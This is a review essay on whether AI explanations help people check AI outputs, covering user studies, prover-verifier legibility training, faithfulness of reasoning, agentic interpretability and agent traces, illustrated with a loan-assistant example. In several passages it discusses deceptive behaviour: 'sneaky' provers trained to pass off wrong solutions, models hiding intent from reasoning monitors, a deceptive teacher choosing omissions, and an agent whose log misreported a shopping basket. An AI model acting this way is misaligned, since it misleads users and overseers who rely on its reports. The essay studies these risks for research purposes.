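Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning text and one-sided arguments are "persuasive but not informative", meaning that they lead people to accept more answers, right or wrong. The table doesn't support this for reasoning text, because people who saw it accepted more right answers but not more wrong ones. The conclusion fits one-sided arguments somewhat better, because they raised acceptance of wrong answers by about 4 points, though they raised acceptance of right answers by nearly 14.

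They also say that reasoning text and one-sided arguments significantly increased false trust compared with the answer alone. But in their own figures, false trust was highest with the answer alone and lower with every kind of explanation. In a footnote, they acknowledge the high figure and suggest that people who knew little about the subject couldn't judge a bare answer. That may well be true, but it would mean that the explanations gave these people some basis for judging.

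The paper's recommendation to show arguments for and against an answer is better supported. People who saw both sides accepted the fewest wrong answers and had the lowest false trust. People who saw summaries also accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones than those who saw the answer alone, although the paper claims that only showing both sides had this effect. The gap between right and wrong answers accepted was about 21 points with either both sides or the full reasoning text, compared with 6 with the answer alone.

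The groups are too small to show which kind of explanation is best. People who saw both sides accepted 45 of 96 wrong answers, compared with 52. A rough 95% interval for that difference runs from 21 percentage points lower to 7 higher, and it would probably be wider if it accounted for each person giving eight judgements. The paper's main text reports no significance tests. Even the 15-point difference between the gaps for the reasoning text and the answer alone could be due to chance. The study gives some reason to try showing both sides, but it doesn't establish that explanations in general help or harm.

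People's opinions of the explanations were a poor guide to how well the explanations helped them judge answers. Participants said the one-sided argument helped them understand how the AI reached its answer 83% of the time, compared with 56.5% for the reasoning text, even though a different model had written the argument afterwards. They accepted 87% of the answers when they found the reasoning text helpful and 36% when they didn't, but judged 56% correctly in the first case and 67% in the second. Slightly more than half of the answers were wrong when participants didn't find the text helpful, so a confusing text may be a weak but useful sign that the answer is wrong.

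### What readers like, and what sounds certain

People may also prefer a layout that doesn't help them find mistakes. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, compared six formats for GPT-5's solutions to arithmetic, factual and logic problems. They planted a single mistake, such as a wrong sum or a false premise, in some of the solutions. Fifty participants said whether each solution contained a mistake and, if so, where.

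| Format | Overall favourite | Saw a mistake in a sound text | Found the planted mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 6% | 12.5% | 60.0% |
| Plain step-by-step reasoning | 22% | 7.7% | 95.5% |
| Reasoning chosen by majority vote | 0% | 12.5% | 73.2% |
| Plan, then solution | 26% | 19.2% | 57.1% |
| Series of smaller problems | 22% | 20.8% | 90.5% |
| General template, then solution | 14% | 17.4% | 52.2% |

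The most popular format, a plan followed by a solution, did badly on both tests, and plain step-by-step reasoning did best. Lim and colleagues conclude that people's preferences don't match what helps them check, but the results don't fully fit that conclusion. Plain reasoning was nearly as popular as the plan. When the explanation was a series of smaller problems, people found most of the planted mistakes, but they also saw the most mistakes that weren't there.

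The numbers are also small. The difference in popularity between 26% and 22% is two people. Each participant judged each format on only one problem in this part of the study, so 7.7% and 20.8% probably represent 2 false alarms in 26 sound texts and 5 in 24. The participants, recruited in classes at one university, also knew they were looking for mistakes, so they may have looked more carefully than a loan officer would on a busy day.

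A much larger study by Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), *Critical or Compliant?*, tested whether people examine an explanation less carefully when it sounds certain. Each of its 800 participants saw a picture and a description of a situation, an AI's verdict on whether it was morally acceptable, and the AI's reasoning. The researchers altered some of the reasoning by removing a step, adding a contradiction, or inventing a detail. They also varied the tone from hedged ("might", "perhaps") to confident ("definitely", "without doubt").

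People reported an error 69% of the time when an explanation contained a contradiction, 66% when it contained an invented detail, and only 39% when it was missing a step. They also reported one in 15.5% of the sound explanations. When the researchers examined explanations from six models without planting errors, missing steps were the most common fault. An officer might notice if the assistant gave two different incomes for an applicant, but not that it had not accounted for her savings.

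When an explanation had a hedged tone, 50.4% of people reported an error, compared with 47.0% for a neutral tone and 40.5% for a confident one. Tone made almost no difference to how much they agreed with the verdict or trusted the system. The error-report percentages seem to include sound explanations, because people reported errors in well over half of the flawed ones, so some of the drop with a confident tone may be fewer false alarms. But Park and colleagues found the clearest effect on explanations with missing steps, so a confident tone probably did lead people to miss some real faults.

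People who noticed an error rated their trust in the system at 1.99 out of 7 on average. Those who missed one rated it at 3.12, close to the 3.23 from people who had read sound reasoning. Missing the error may not have caused the higher trust, since people who already agreed with the verdict may have read less critically. The study also used moral questions, which lack agreed answers, and nobody had to act on the verdict. Still, *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) describes a similar problem with AI agents, where people accepted a wrong outcome because the process looked reasonable.

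### When checking is cheap

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people weigh the effort of checking an explanation against what they stand to gain, rather than being unable to resist a plausible one. In many earlier experiments, checking the explanation took about as much work as doing the task, so people had little reason to check it.

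Suppose the loan officer thinks one recommendation in 20 is wrong, and that accepting a wrong one would create an hour of extra work for her. She can then expect a check that always catches the mistake to save her an average of three minutes per recommendation (60 ÷ 20), so the check is worth doing only if it takes less time than that. She would spend one minute comparing an income figure with a payslip, but not 20 minutes reassessing the whole application. If the assistant improved until only one recommendation in 100 was wrong, the check would save her an average of only 36 seconds. More accurate systems may therefore need explanations that are quicker to check, unless mistakes become more serious.

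Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account with 731 people and a simulated AI that helped them solve mazes. Each maze had four possible exits. The AI suggested one and was right 80% of the time. Some participants also saw its path highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall.

The highlighted path made no difference to over-reliance on small mazes, which people could easily solve alone. It made no clear difference on medium mazes either, though the researchers had expected it to. It reduced over-reliance on the largest mazes, where checking whether the path crosses a wall is much easier than searching a 50-by-50 grid.

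The same path written as a list of directions ("left, up, right") didn't help compared with the AI's suggestion alone, presumably because people had to trace it onto the maze themselves. In a small exploratory test, the path turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong answer. Paying people 50 cents instead of 1 cent for each correct maze also reduced over-reliance, as one would expect if they were weighing effort against reward.

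The last experiment measured how much people valued the explanations. Participants could earn 100 credits for a maze with only the AI's suggestion, or fewer credits if they also got an explanation. They were willing to give up about 19 more credits for an explanation that highlighted the path than for a written one.

Fok and Weld argue more generally that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they help people verify the answer. They compare a good explanation to the solution of a hard mathematical puzzle, which may take a long time to find but is quick to check. For example, a reader can check the answer that Einstein was born in Ulm against a passage from a trusted source. Highlighted phrases in a film review aren't enough to verify that the review is positive, because the rest of the review might outweigh them.

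Fok and Weld sorted 29 tasks from earlier studies by whether the explanation let users check the AI's answer. In the five where it did, people and AI together did better than either alone. In 21 others, including one on lending, users couldn't check the answer this way, and the combination did no better. In the remaining three, the combination did better, but it also did so without explanations. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld sorted the studies when the results were already known, so they could have counted an explanation as checkable because it had worked.

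On this account, an explanation doesn't have to be faithful to help with a single decision. If the AI had guessed the exit and found a valid path to it afterwards, the path would still prove that the exit was right. That may be enough for someone deciding whether to accept an answer, but not for the refused applicant, who wants to know what actually counted against her.

The maze experiments also tested explanations under favourable conditions. Their explanations exposed every mistake, whereas a language model's explanation may not reveal one. And a valid path proves that a maze has a way out, but nothing in a loan application can prove that someone will repay.

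### Where explanations have helped

More recent experiments mostly support the idea that explanations need to make checking easier. They also suggest what kind of help people need.

Explanations have helped when they gave people evidence they could quickly judge for themselves. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), people checked details that an AI system had extracted from articles about threatened animals, such as whether a study took place in Scotland or Canada. About 30% of the details were wrong. Participants had either the full article, three relevant passages from it, or a language model's explanation of the answer. The passages and the explanation both saved time. People with the passages judged about as accurately as those with the full article, while people with the explanation accepted more answers and missed more mistakes.

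The researchers had told the model to justify every answer, including the wrong ones, so a more balanced explanation might have done better. Irons and colleagues also think the full article may be safer for complex answers, since a few passages can leave out something important.

According to *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), Sunnie Kim and colleagues found in 2025 that explanations alone made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while links to sources were associated with less over-reliance. *PaperTrail* (2026) adds that sources also supported appropriate reliance when the model was right. In a fact-checking study described in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), explanations did not increase over-reliance, unlike in many earlier experiments. Participants could open two passages of evidence for each claim, and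 64% opened both every time. Some participants caught persuasive but misleading explanations by checking the evidence.

The evidence also has to be in a form that people can use. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) compared two ways of supporting a chatbot's claims about data. Some people could open a citation showing the steps and results of the analysis, and others saw the computer code. People rated wrong claims as less accurate when they had citations than when they had code or no explanation. The code may have contained everything needed to check a claim, but reading it takes more work and skill.

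Explanations have also helped when they made mistakes visible, as the blue line in the maze did. Kim and colleagues found that people relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself. Arguments for and against an answer may help similarly, by giving the reader a specific doubt to look into. A fluent justification that removes such signs makes wrong answers harder to spot.

To help, an explanation must also tell people something they couldn't work out themselves. Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, had 19 students judge answers to competition maths problems. The students were right 83.6% of the time with the answer alone and 80.9% with a justification, a difference of only four judgements out of 152 in each condition. They could already judge most of the answers correctly without a justification. Language models that had to judge without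 reasoning first improved from 55% to 85% accuracy when they saw the justification.

Zhu and colleagues also propose a score that an uncritical reader can't inflate. They sort answers into four groups, according to whether the answer is right and whether a reader judges it correctly without a justification:

score = average share of correct judgements with the justification, across the four groups

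If a model is right 90% of the time, a reader who accepts every answer judges 90% of them correctly. But when the four groups count equally, that reader scores only 50%, because they judge every answer correctly in two groups and none correctly in the other two.

When language models were the readers, more accurate models did not get better scores, and the flaws in their justifications for wrong answers were often harder to spot. Rewriting a justification in a different style didn't help either. Adding new information did, such as a comparison with the model's other attempts at the same problem or the results of an outside fact-check. Comparing attempts can reveal a disagreement even when nobody knows which attempt is right, whereas a system with a reliable fact-checker should arguably just correct its answer.

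Finally, people need a reason to check an answer, such as the larger bonus in the maze experiment, and enough knowledge to check it. An explanation adds little when a question is very easy. In the study by Felder and colleagues, people judged 16 or 17 of 18 answers correctly whether they saw the raw reasoning or a clearer display of it. An explanation can help more with a harder question, but only if the reader can recognise a mistake when the explanation points to it.

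The loan officer meets these conditions for some parts of the assistant's advice. If the assistant says that the applicant earns €2,100 a month and links to her payslip, the officer can confirm the figure in seconds. She can also check a claim that the bank doesn't lend for more than 36 months if the assistant links to the rule. But to check a claim that applicants like this one tend not to repay, she would need the bank's records on similar borrowers, and even with those she couldn't know whether this applicant would repay.

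## Can an AI system be made to explain itself in terms its users grasp?

Developers can try to make a model's explanations more useful in at least two ways. They can train the model to write text that a less capable reader can check, or have it act as a teacher that finds out what the user already knows and builds on that. Checkable text would help a loan officer, for example, decide whether the model's advice is right, while teaching is meant to help her understand the model itself.

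### A game between a strong writer and a weak checker

In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI first trained a model from the GPT-4 family on school maths problems, rewarding it only for correct answers, not for readability. It became very accurate, but it started solving each problem in several ways at once, and its solutions eventually became largely unintelligible. As this training went on, people who had 45 seconds to judge a solution got slower and less accurate.

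Kirchner and colleagues call a text legible if a reader can understand it well enough to spot any errors. A text that is easy to follow but hides a mistake would not qualify. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that researchers don't agree on what the word means. Emmons and colleagues, for example, ask only whether a person could read and follow the text.

To train for legibility in their stricter sense, Kirchner and colleagues adapted an earlier idea called a prover-verifier game. The prover is a large model that writes solutions, and the verifier is a much smaller model that scores how likely each solution is to be correct. An instruction gives the prover one of two roles. In the helpful role it should write correct solutions that the verifier accepts, and in the sneaky role it should write wrong solutions that the verifier accepts. Training goes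 in rounds:

1. The researchers train a fresh verifier on problems with known answers, using equal numbers of right and wrong solutions from earlier provers.
2. They train a fresh prover in both roles on different problems, with rewards based on that verifier's scores.
3. They add the new prover's solutions, including its successful tricks, to the verifier's training material and start again.

The reward compares each solution with the others that the prover wrote for the same problem in the same role. If V′ is the verifier's score minus the average score of that batch, then

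- reward = V′ if V′ is above zero and the solution fits the role
- reward = −V′ if V′ is above zero and the solution doesn't fit the role
- reward = −1 if V′ is zero or below

Suppose a batch of four solutions scores 5, 3, 1 and −1, an average of 2. The last two columns show what each solution would earn in each role.

| Score | V′ | Is the solution right? | Reward if helpful | Reward if sneaky |
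|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | Yes | 3 | −3 |
| 3 | 1 | No | −1 | 1 |
| 1 | −1 | Yes | −1 | −1 |
| −1 | −3 | No | −1 | −1 |

The third solution is correct, but even the helpful prover loses a point for it because the verifier found it unconvincing. Kirchner and colleagues also tried a reward that put correctness first, but it worked less well. They suspect that the two roles quickly developed different styles, so the verifier could tell them apart without looking for mistakes.

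Ideally, the helpful prover is always correct and the verifier always accepts its solutions (completeness), and no prover of the same kind can get the verifier to accept a wrong solution (soundness). Kirchner and colleagues prove that an idealised version of the game has a stable outcome exactly when both conditions hold. Real networks don't satisfy the proof's assumptions, so the case for the method depends on the experiments.

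### What the game did for human readers

The verifiers became harder to fool over the rounds, and the sneaky solutions became more subtle. An early one, about a lemonade stall, digressed into the meaning of the word "lemonade". A later one concerns two flatmates who have 1,150 square feet to paint and need a gallon for every 400. The solution is tidy throughout, but it gives 1,150 ÷ 400 as 3.25 instead of 2.875, so the flatmates buy four gallons instead of three and pay $100 each instead of $75.

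Kirchner and colleagues then showed solutions from the helpful prover to 75 people, who made almost 16,000 judgements under the same 45-second limit, without a calculator or scratch paper. They judged solutions from later rounds faster and more accurately. By the end of training, the solutions were as easy to judge as those the model had written before it, and the model solved substantially more problems. No human readers took part in the training, so text that suited a small model also suited people.

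There is weaker evidence that the sneaky solutions became harder for people to catch. It comes from a pilot in which ten people saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or tiredness may have affected the results.

The verifier has to be weaker than the prover, but not too weak. Training went similarly when the verifier's initial training had used between a thousandth and about a sixtieth as much computing power as the prover's. When it had used a ten-thousandth, the prover wrote gibberish, with repeated promises to introduce "useful notations". When the verifier was as large as the prover, the prover solved problems well but its solutions were hard to read. Kirchner and colleagues couldn't rule out that badly chosen settings caused these failures.

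They distinguish legibility from an explanation of how the model reasoned. A reader can check the answer in a legible solution without knowing how the model found it. The officer could use one to check the assistant's calculation of monthly repayments, but it wouldn't show her why the assistant advised a refusal.

### The cost of legibility

In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026), the legible model got 60% of answers right, compared with 80% for the model trained only for correctness. This loss of accuracy is called the legibility tax. One likely cause is that the model has to use the same text both to work out the answer and to convince the verifier, like a mathematician who must do all her rough work in the form of a finished proof.

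Kirchner and colleagues suggested using one model to solve problems and another to explain the solutions, and Kim and Lee tried it. Their solver learns only to get the right answer. A second model, the translator, rewrites the solution so that a weak verifier can check it, but must keep the solver's answer even when it is wrong. The translator loses reward if it defends a wrong answer unusually convincingly. A sneaky translator, meanwhile, learns to argue for wrong answers, as in the original game.

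The solver got 57.0% of the test problems right, and the translator's versions got 56.9%. A model that Kim and Lee trained with their own version of the ordinary game got 22.3%. They acknowledge that much of this gap could be because they didn't let the ordinary prover reason before it wrote its proof. They also used small, old models and did no tests with people. The translations became shorter and more structured, but nobody has shown that readers check them better.

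Kim and Lee call a translation "faithful" if it ends with the solver's answer, as 99.8% of translations did. This is a much weaker test than whether the translation matches the reasoning that produced the answer, since the translator could discard that reasoning and invent a different argument. That is harmless in mathematics, where a proof's validity doesn't depend on who found it, but the refused applicant would get a justification written after the fact by a model that hadn't made the decision.

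Other researchers kept the idea of a weaker reader but changed the task. In *Tandem Training for Language Models* (2025), a strong "senior" model hands its half-finished work to a weaker "junior" one at random moments. The senior is rewarded only if they succeed together, so it has to reason in a way the junior can continue. *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (2026) uses several models as listeners, which made the reasoning shorter and reduced remarks such as "Wait" and "Hold on". These remarks fell by about 0.6 per text on the two benchmarks with the largest drops.

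A shorter text with fewer changes of direction is probably easier to read, but it may skip a step that only a strong model can fill in. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* warns that a text can skip such a step even when every sentence seems to follow from the one before.

### Does pleasing the reader make the text less faithful?

The main objection to training for legibility is that it rewards the text of an explanation without checking whether that text is faithful, meaning that it matches the computation. Suppose the bank rewards its assistant whenever loan officers find its reasoning sound. If the assistant writes that the applicant's religion counts against her, the officers object and the reward falls. As with Hubinger's gold coins, training might make the assistant stop weighing religion or only stop mentioning it, and the reward doesn't favour the first change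 over the second.

Kirchner and colleagues themselves write that pressure on a model's reasoning text could make the model more likely to hide its intent, which is one of their reasons for suggesting a separate translator. A translator leaves the original reasoning unchanged, so an expert could still search it for warning signs, but the user reads only the polished version.

Rewarding faithfulness directly doesn't fully solve the problem, because developers can only reward a measurement of it. *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026) describes models trained to score higher on faithfulness tests. In the texts whose scores had risen most, the researchers found some real improvement, with reasoning that fitted the answer better, but also rationalisation after the fact. They chose these texts for their large score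 increases, so the sample doesn't show how common rationalisation is.

Simply asking for better explanations seems to achieve little. In *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026), DeepSeek-V3.2 judged whether 100 short texts were positive or negative. When told to explain why each step was necessary, it wrote an average of 17.6 steps instead of 12.3, but a measure of how much the answer needed those steps rose only from 14.1% to 15.4%. A different prompt raised the measure by 8.7 points, but accuracy fell from 95% to 76%.

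One promising reply to the objection is to reward an explanation for agreeing with the model's behaviour. *It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency* (2026) proposes changing the factors a model called decisive in its reasoning and checking whether the model then acts as that reasoning implies. If the assistant says it refused because of the 48-month term, the developer changes the term to 24 months and runs the application again. An assistant that had actually refused because of religion would refuse again and lose the reward. But if both the term and religion mattered, the explanation could pass while leaving out religion. Other recent work, listed in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, rewards reasoning that helps an observer predict the model, or tries to make the answer depend more on the reasoning.

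I think the objection is strong when the only reward is the reader's approval, and weaker when training also includes a check that persuasion can't affect. In the prover-verifier game, that check is the answer key. A sneaky solution may convince the verifier in one round, but the researchers know it is wrong and use it to train the next verifier. The bank has no answer key for the people it refuses, because it never learns whether they would have repaid.

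### A model that teaches its user

In *agentic interpretability*, a model actively helps a person understand it through a conversation of several exchanges. It forms and uses a mental model of the person to help them form a better mental model of it. Been Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025), in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, contrast this with "inspective" methods, in which researchers open up a model and study it. "Agentic" refers here to the model taking the initiative as a teacher, not to AI agents that book flights or write software.

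The definition has three components:

- *Proactive assistance:* the model offers clarifications and suggests things to explore, without waiting for the right question.
- *Multi-turn interaction:* understanding builds up over a conversation, with room for corrections and follow-up questions.
- *Mutual mental model:* the model keeps track of what the person knows and misunderstands, while the person learns how the model behaves.

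Kim and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary chess tutor. It detects that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with slower positional play, and sets puzzles just beyond what the player can do alone. The loan assistant could teach in a similar way.

Suppose a loan officer asks an AI assistant why it advised refusing a self-employed plumber. The assistant asks her what it would advise if he earned the same amount as an employee. She expects another refusal, because she thinks his debts are the problem. The assistant runs the altered application and advises approval. Her wrong guess shows that she hasn't understood how it treats irregular income, so it leaves out his debts and shows her several cases that differ only in how steady the earnings are.

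The assistant then offers a harder case that she hasn't asked about, a factory worker who earns most of his pay as a December bonus. She correctly predicts that it will advise a refusal, but objects that the bonus comes every year. The assistant tries the application again with three years of bank statements and still advises a refusal. She now knows to distrust its advice about workers at that factory.

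In this conversation the assistant runs each altered application instead of predicting what it would do. This matters because, as Kim and colleagues admit, models often can't explain why they behave as they do, much as native speakers can form correct sentences but struggle to state the rules. Kim and colleagues propose that the person and the model investigate together by trying new cases and discussing the results.

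*KnowThyself* (Prasai, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes a working system that also gets its answers from tests. A user uploads a model and asks about it in plain language. A language model rewrites the question, a router sends it to a suitable analysis tool, and the user gets an interactive picture with an explanation. This makes tools that used to require programming available to many more people, but a language model writes the explanation, which could misdescribe what the tool found.

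### Where the teacher falls short

Kim and colleagues propose a research programme and report no experiment. They acknowledge that conversation is an inefficient way to get a complete explanation. The officer learns only about the cases that come up, and may never think to ask about religion.

Success is also hard to measure. Nobody can observe the officer's mental model directly, so Kim and colleagues suggest testing whether she can predict the assistant's behaviour in new cases, or whether she does her job better. But her questions are part of the method. Another officer would ask different ones and get different explanations, and if he then predicted the assistant better, it would be hard to tell whether the method or the officer was responsible. Kim and colleagues hope that language models can stand in for people in early tests. That is cheap but risky, because Hong and Roth's AI judge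 often made different predictions from their volunteers.

The method's most serious limit is that it relies on a cooperative model. A deceptive teacher could use its picture of the officer to choose omissions she wouldn't notice. Kim and colleagues therefore think inspective methods may be better suited to high-stakes safety work. They also suggest combining the two approaches by questioning a model while altering its internals, much as surgeons talk to a patient during brain surgery. A lying model would then have to keep its story consistent with changes the researchers could see, but a bank officer has no means of running such a test.

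What an AI model learns about its user can do harm, even if the model is honest. If the assistant learned that the officer trusts precise figures, it could choose figures to make her accept its advice rather than to clarify it, and she might not notice the difference.

### Can people learn from a system that exceeds them?

Teaching users is harder when the system has knowledge that no person has. Chess is a good test because programs have long played better than any human. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself, without any human games. Even so, *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* found many human concepts in its network. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) looked for concepts that humans didn't already have.

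They started with positions on which two late versions of AlphaZero, one clearly stronger, disagreed about the best move. For each position, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero preferred with worse lines that it had considered. They assumed that some concept explained the preference, and that it corresponded to a direction in the network's internal activity. If z⁺ and z⁻ are the activity along the better and the worse line, they searched for a list of numbers v such that

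v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻ at every step

The product v · z measures how strongly the concept is present. When the plan was to avoid something, they reversed the inequality. Of all the lists that met the condition, they chose the one whose entries had the smallest total size, which tends to set most entries to zero and remove irrelevant detail.

Most of the candidate concepts were useless or already familiar, so Schut and colleagues filtered them. They trained an earlier version of AlphaZero that didn't know a concept on example positions, then tested it on new ones. Only 2.4% of the concepts passed this test. They also dropped any concept that patterns from human games could reproduce at least as well as patterns from AlphaZero's games. This removed 27.1% of the remainder, which would leave about 17 of every 1,000 candidates.

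Four of the world's best players then tried to learn some of the concepts. A 2023 preprint of the study, *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, names them as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each solved four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's preferred lines for the same puzzles, and then solved new puzzles on the same concepts. They received no name or description for any concept. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

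| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further, which provoked the opponent into advancing a pawn, and then brought it back to the square the grandmaster had chosen. This seemingly pointless detour weakened the opponent's king by drawing the pawn forward, and in one line of play that made a queen sacrifice worthwhile several moves later. The grandmaster had solved none of the four puzzles on this concept before the lesson, and two of four new ones afterwards.

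Results improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. The reported standard error of 0.12 looks too small, because eight gains, three ties and two losses, counted in whole puzzles, can't give one below about 0.3. The gain may well be more than luck, but it is less certain than the paper suggests.

The study also had no comparison group that solved the second set of puzzles without seeing AlphaZero's lines. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the lessons may simply have encouraged players to look for strange moves, though they think players this experienced already do that. They call the study a proof of concept.

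The grandmasters got better at predicting AlphaZero's moves, but neither they nor the researchers could fully put the concepts into words. Schut and colleagues describe one as roughly "dynamic piece maneuvers that span the chess board", and warn that such labels oversimplify. A grandmaster can still use such a concept during a game, but a loan officer who had only learned to anticipate the assistant's refusals would have no reason to give the applicant.

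The players were also exceptionally well prepared, whereas a new officer might learn nothing from examples alone. The preprint suggests letting people try their own moves and see how AlphaZero responds, which would make the lesson more like the conversations Kim and colleagues have in mind.

### New words for machine concepts

If human language has no word for a machine's concept, people could add one. *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to do this with a small open model, Gemma-3-4B-IT. A language model represents each word as a list of numbers. The researchers add a new word and train only its numbers, using examples of what the word should mean. To teach a word for "single-sentence", they use requests such as "Give me a [new word] answer", each followed by a one-sentence reply.

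They then ask the model what the new word means. Its description might be nonsense, so they put the description in place of the word and see whether the model behaves the same way. Their score is the share of the intended change that this produces:

(result with the description − ordinary result) ÷ (result in the training examples − ordinary result)

Across seven simple concepts, such as flattery and short answers, the new words produced 92% of the intended change on average. Longer descriptions, which a stronger model compiled from Gemma's answers to a questionnaire, produced 83%. The first one-word synonym Gemma offered produced 25%.

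Some synonyms worked on models but would not make sense to people. Gemma gave "lack" as a synonym for the single-sentence word, though no English speaker would guess that a "lack answer" is a short one. When the researchers asked Gemma for "a lack answer", its replies shrank from an average of 42.9 sentences to 15.8, about 65% of the intended change. The word also worked on Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose median reply fell from 37 sentences to 4.

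A description can therefore pass this test and still mislead a person. For a word that stood for incorrect answers, the compiled description called for random words, strings of characters and refusals to engage. It scored 127%, meaning it made answers even worse than the training examples did, but someone who read it would expect gibberish, not incorrect answers. The test shows that a description affects the model, but only a test with people could show whether it helps them understand the model.

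Most of these were ordinary human concepts, which made the results easy to check. One was closer to a machine's own concept. It covered answers that a stronger model would rate as more probable than a reference answer. The new word produced such answers 67% of the time, compared with 28% when the researchers put a few examples in the prompt. Someone could use the word to get these answers without being able to say what they have in common.

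### The argument that full understanding is impossible

Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that there are limits no method can remove. He makes two claims. Advanced AI systems will be unable to explain some of their decisions accurately, and people will be unable to understand some of the explanations that the systems can give. In *On Controllability of AI* (2020), he defines unexplainability as the impossibility of an explanation that is both "100% accurate and comprehensible". The argument can be put like this:

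1. A completely accurate explanation must include everything that contributed to the decision.
2. For some decisions by an advanced AI, that is more than a person can take in.
3. A shorter explanation leaves something out, so it isn't completely accurate.
4. Understanding an algorithm takes a minimum level of intelligence, and some algorithms will require more than humans have.
5. Therefore, people can't fully understand some decisions by advanced AI.

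The first three steps are hard to dispute, but they set a standard that almost no explanation meets. A doctor who says that a patient's cough comes from pneumonia leaves out nearly everything happening in the lungs, yet the patient can still decide whether to take the antibiotics. The fourth step is more troubling because there might be no simpler explanation that is accurate enough to be useful.

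The experiments don't refute the argument. Schut and colleagues picked concepts they had already found to be teachable, and even then the grandmasters missed about half of the final puzzles. Kirchner and colleagues' smallest verifier may have been too weak to check anything. But their other verifiers could usefully check a model with up to a thousand times their training compute, so a reader doesn't have to match a system to catch some of its errors. Yampolskiy's conclusion also covers only some decisions and explanations, and leaves open how much people can understand about the rest.

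A partial explanation can still be useful if people know where it stops working. Suppose the bank finds that a simple rule about debts and income predicts the assistant's advice for 94 of 100 new salaried applicants, but for only 61 of 100 self-employed ones. The officer can use the rule to explain most salaried cases and to notice unusual advice. For self-employed applicants, she knows that she doesn't understand the assistant's advice and should assess their applications herself. The applicant could also learn that a 24-month term would have changed her result. The bank could confirm this by rerunning the application with that term, even if nobody could list everything else that affected the decision.

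Partial explanations are much less useful against a hidden danger, because they may leave out the part that would reveal it. *On Controllability of AI* quotes the researcher Bill Hibbard's worry that if we can't comprehend an AI's thoughts, we won't be able to tell how they are affected by conflicts between its interests and ours.

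## What do users of AI agents need to see?

An AI agent acts over many steps, so its user has to follow what it is doing as well as judge the result. Suppose a traveller asks an agent to book her a flight and a hotel for a conference. The agent makes a plan, searches several websites, compares fares, fills in forms and pays. Each time it uses an outside program, such as a flight search or a payment form, it makes a tool call, sending the program an input and getting an output back. If it searches for the wrong week, every later step may still look sensible, and the traveller may not notice the mistake until the agent has spent her money.

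The loan applicant wanted the reason for one output. Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *From Features to Actions*, describe an agent's run as a chain instead:

s₀, a₀, o₀, s₁, a₁, o₁, s₂ …

At each step, s is the agent's internal state, including its plan and memory, a is the action it takes, and o is what it observes afterwards. The traveller may want to know why the agent took one action rather than another, given what it had found by then, or at which step a mistake began. A list of the factors behind a single output doesn't answer either question.

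### Long records and missed mistakes

Many agents show their users a trace, a running record of plans, actions and results. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* describes how 12 employees of a large technology firm used Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser. They could see its plan, a description of every action, summaries of groups of actions, and screenshots. One task was to work out how much a family of four that visits the Seattle Aquarium four times a year would save by buying annual passes instead of daily tickets.

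Ten of the 12 attempts ended in a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it, which only three of the six participants noticed. Only two participants noticed the agent's assumption that the family lived outside Washington state, which affected the price. Many participants found the trace verbose or repetitive, and several looked mainly at the final answer.

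Reading the agent's log didn't always help participants notice its mistakes. One participant ordered a pizza with side dishes and read in the log that the agent had added three items to the basket. The participant believed this, but the basket in the browser contained only two.

### What the legibility principle asks for

An international group that met in Singapore in May 2026 produced ten principles for managing agents. The group wants people to be able to understand what an agent did (legibility) and reconstruct it (auditability). For auditability, it wants logs to cover inputs, tool calls, outputs, outcomes and reasoning, including plans the agent rejected, and to reveal any tampering.

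Legibility can't replace such logs. If the only account of the traveller's booking were a friendly summary, nobody could check it.

The group divides the work of making agents legible:

- Developers should build displays that explain the plan, the tools and the reasoning, and combine them with signs of whether the agent kept to its rules. A bare list of actions is not enough.
- Deployers should decide which consequential decisions the agent brings to the user's attention as they happen, and how serious a decision must be to qualify.
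- Where several agents share a task, the industry needs common conventions for how they explain their actions to one another, to the user and to the cloud company that hosts them.

The explanation should also cover more than the model. The group cites Anthropic's view that legibility extends to the tools, the software that connects them to the model, and the environment they run in. If a cheap flight is missing from the agent's shortlist, the model may have rejected it or the airline's website may have failed to load, and the model's reasoning text might not show which.

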